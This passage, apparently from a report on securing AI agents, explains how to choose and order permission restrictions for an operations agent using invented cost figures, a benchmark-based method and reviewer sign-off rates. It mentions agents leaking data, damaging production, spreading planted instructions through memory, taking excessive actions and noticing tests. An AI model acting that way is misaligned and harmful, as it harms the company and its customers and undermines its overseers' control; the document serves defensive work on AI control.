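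| D (correct) | Suggests markings for a person to review, leaves the lines out and tells the analyst | The analyst gets a safe but incomplete summary |

The agent would plausibly have ten permissions and four affordances, including the agency's networks and its classification guide. Pistillo and colleagues remove two permissions: adding markings to the notes and writing summaries from unmarked lines. Answer D requires neither permission, because the agent can suggest a marking without writing it into the notes.

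Removing the edit permission blocks answer A, and removing the permission to summarise unmarked lines blocks answer C. Blocking answer B probably requires removing both, because an agent that could still edit might mark a line as unclassified and then summarise it, as it is allowed to do with marked lines.

The agent keeps all four affordances and its permission to read top-secret documents. A ranking by severity would probably have put that permission first for restriction, but the agent needs it to suggest sensible markings.

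The example is only a demonstration. Pistillo and colleagues don't report any model's answers to the question or test whether the two restrictions reduce leaks, and they assume software can enforce both. They acknowledge the usual weaknesses of benchmarks, such as unrealistic questions, gaps in coverage and models that notice they are being tested.

Gaps in the benchmark's coverage are particularly serious here because the method can't find a harm that no question covers. The classification question, for example, doesn't cover an outsider planting instructions in the notes or an agent misreading an existing marking. If no other question covered these harms, the agency would have no reason to restrict the permissions they require.

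The method also helps little when the right and wrong answers need the same access. If the operations agent has to choose which of two fixes to deploy, both answers need the deployment credentials. Removing the credentials would block the right fix too, so the company has to narrow them or require approval instead. By contrast, if a ticket asks the agent to send diagnostic files to an unfamiliar address, only the wrong answer needs an open outbound connection, so the company should restrict outbound connections.

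The method produces an unordered set of restrictions. A company could order them by how often the model gives each wrong answer and how much harm would follow, but it would still need to know the downsides of each restriction.

### An order for the operations agent

This example compares four restrictions on the operations agent, using invented numbers in arbitrary units of money per year. Without any of the restrictions, the expected losses are 50 from data theft, 30 from production damage, 10 from poisoned memory and 5 from overspending, or 95 in total.

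- **An outbound allowlist** limits the agent to listed network destinations. It costs 8 in lost usefulness and removes the theft.
- **A narrower deployment credential** lets the agent deploy only to a test copy of the service, so engineers have to release each fix themselves. It costs 20. It removes production damage and also poisoned memory, on the assumption that planted notes do harm only through later deployments. It halves the theft, because the agent can no longer reach customer data through the live service.
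- **Memory expiry** deletes old notes. It costs 4 and removes poisoned memory.
- **Ending purchases** costs 3 and removes overspending.

Used alone, the credential removes the most loss, 30 + 10 + 25 = 65. A company that ranked restrictions by loss removed would start with the credential, even though the allowlist removes 50 for less than half the cost.

Dividing the loss each restriction removes by its cost gives a better order, as long as the company recalculates after each step. The restriction with the highest figure in each column is the next one to adopt.

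| Restriction | At the start | After the allowlist | After memory expiry | After ending purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound allowlist | **6.25** | | | |
| Narrower credential | 3.25 | 2.00 | 1.50 | **1.50** |
| Memory expiry | 2.50 | **2.50** | | |
| Ending purchases | 1.67 | 1.67 | **1.67** | |

Restricting the credential initially ranks second. Once the allowlist has removed the theft, restricting the credential can remove only 40, or 2.00 per unit of cost, so memory expiry ranks above it. After memory expiry, it can remove only the 30 from production damage, so ending purchases ranks above it too. The order is therefore allowlist, memory expiry, purchases, credential. The first three restrictions together remove 65, the same amount as restricting the credential alone, at a cost of 15 instead of 20.

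The credential is still worth adopting because it then removes 30 of the loss at a cost of 20. It also makes memory expiry redundant, so the company could restore the agent's old notes and save 4. The final set is the allowlist, the end of purchases and the credential, which together remove the whole loss of 95 at a cost of 31.

This procedure works well for a company that adds restrictions one at a time, but it can go wrong with a fixed budget. With 28 to spend, the company would adopt the other three restrictions for 15 and have too little left for the credential. The allowlist and the credential together cost 28 and remove 90. Four restrictions allow only 16 combinations, so the company can check them all.

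#### Changing an estimate

Production damage is hard to estimate because one long outage could do more harm than years of small faults. Only this estimate varies in the table, and each order ends when no remaining restriction would reduce the loss.

| Expected production damage | Order of restriction |
|---|---|
| 30 | Allowlist, memory, purchases, credential |
| 35 | Allowlist, memory, credential, purchases |
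| 45 | Allowlist, credential, purchases |
| 100 | Credential, allowlist, purchases |

The allowlist stays first until production damage exceeds 90, three times the original estimate. The credential's position is much less certain, because it moves to third if damage exceeds about 33 and to second if damage exceeds 40. The company can safely start with the allowlist, but it should study its past outages before deciding what to do next.

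The example optimistically assumes that the allowlist stops all theft. Anthropic warns that any setup with outbound access can still leak data the agent can read. If a fifth of the theft got past the list, the allowlist would still come first, but restricting the credential would move ahead of ending purchases. Memory expiry may also work less well than the example assumes, because an agent can copy a planted instruction into newer notes.

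The company could require sign-off for deployments instead of narrowing the credential. Suppose sign-off costs 10, and the company has already adopted the three cheap restrictions. If reviewers stop 60% of the production damage, roughly the rate at which Yan's participants blocked excessive actions, sign-off removes 18, or 1.8 per unit of cost, compared with 1.5 for the credential. If they stop only 13.6%, the rate among Anthropic's testers, sign-off removes about 4 and costs more than it saves. Neither study tested deployments, so the company should test its own reviewers, perhaps by occasionally submitting a harmless deployment with an obvious fault.

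### When to rank again

A new model can change both how much restrictions hinder the agent and what losses to expect from it. The strict policy tested by Davidovich and colleagues hindered some models far more than others, and in AISI's tests, simulated supply-chain attacks were much more frequent with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that replaces its agent's model should therefore replay past tasks under the current restrictions and reconsider the expected losses, even if the agent's permissions haven't changed.

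A new tool can open a second route to a harm that the company thought it had blocked. If the operations agent gained an email tool whose messages bypassed the allowlist, the allowlist would no longer prevent the theft. A tool server can add tools without anyone at the company asking for them, and a second agent that shares storage with the first can also open a new route. The company should compare the agent's inventory with the one used for the last ranking whenever its tools or the agents sharing its storage change.

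A new use changes the size of the losses. If the company started selling its service to hospitals, an outage could cause far larger losses, and the credential might move from last place to first in the ranking. The change may come from the sales department, so whoever maintains the ranking needs to hear about new customers as well as new software.

Permissions can widen gradually, as when Claude Code accumulates rules that let it skip approval. No single event would then prompt a new ranking, so the company should also review the agent's actual permissions on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months.
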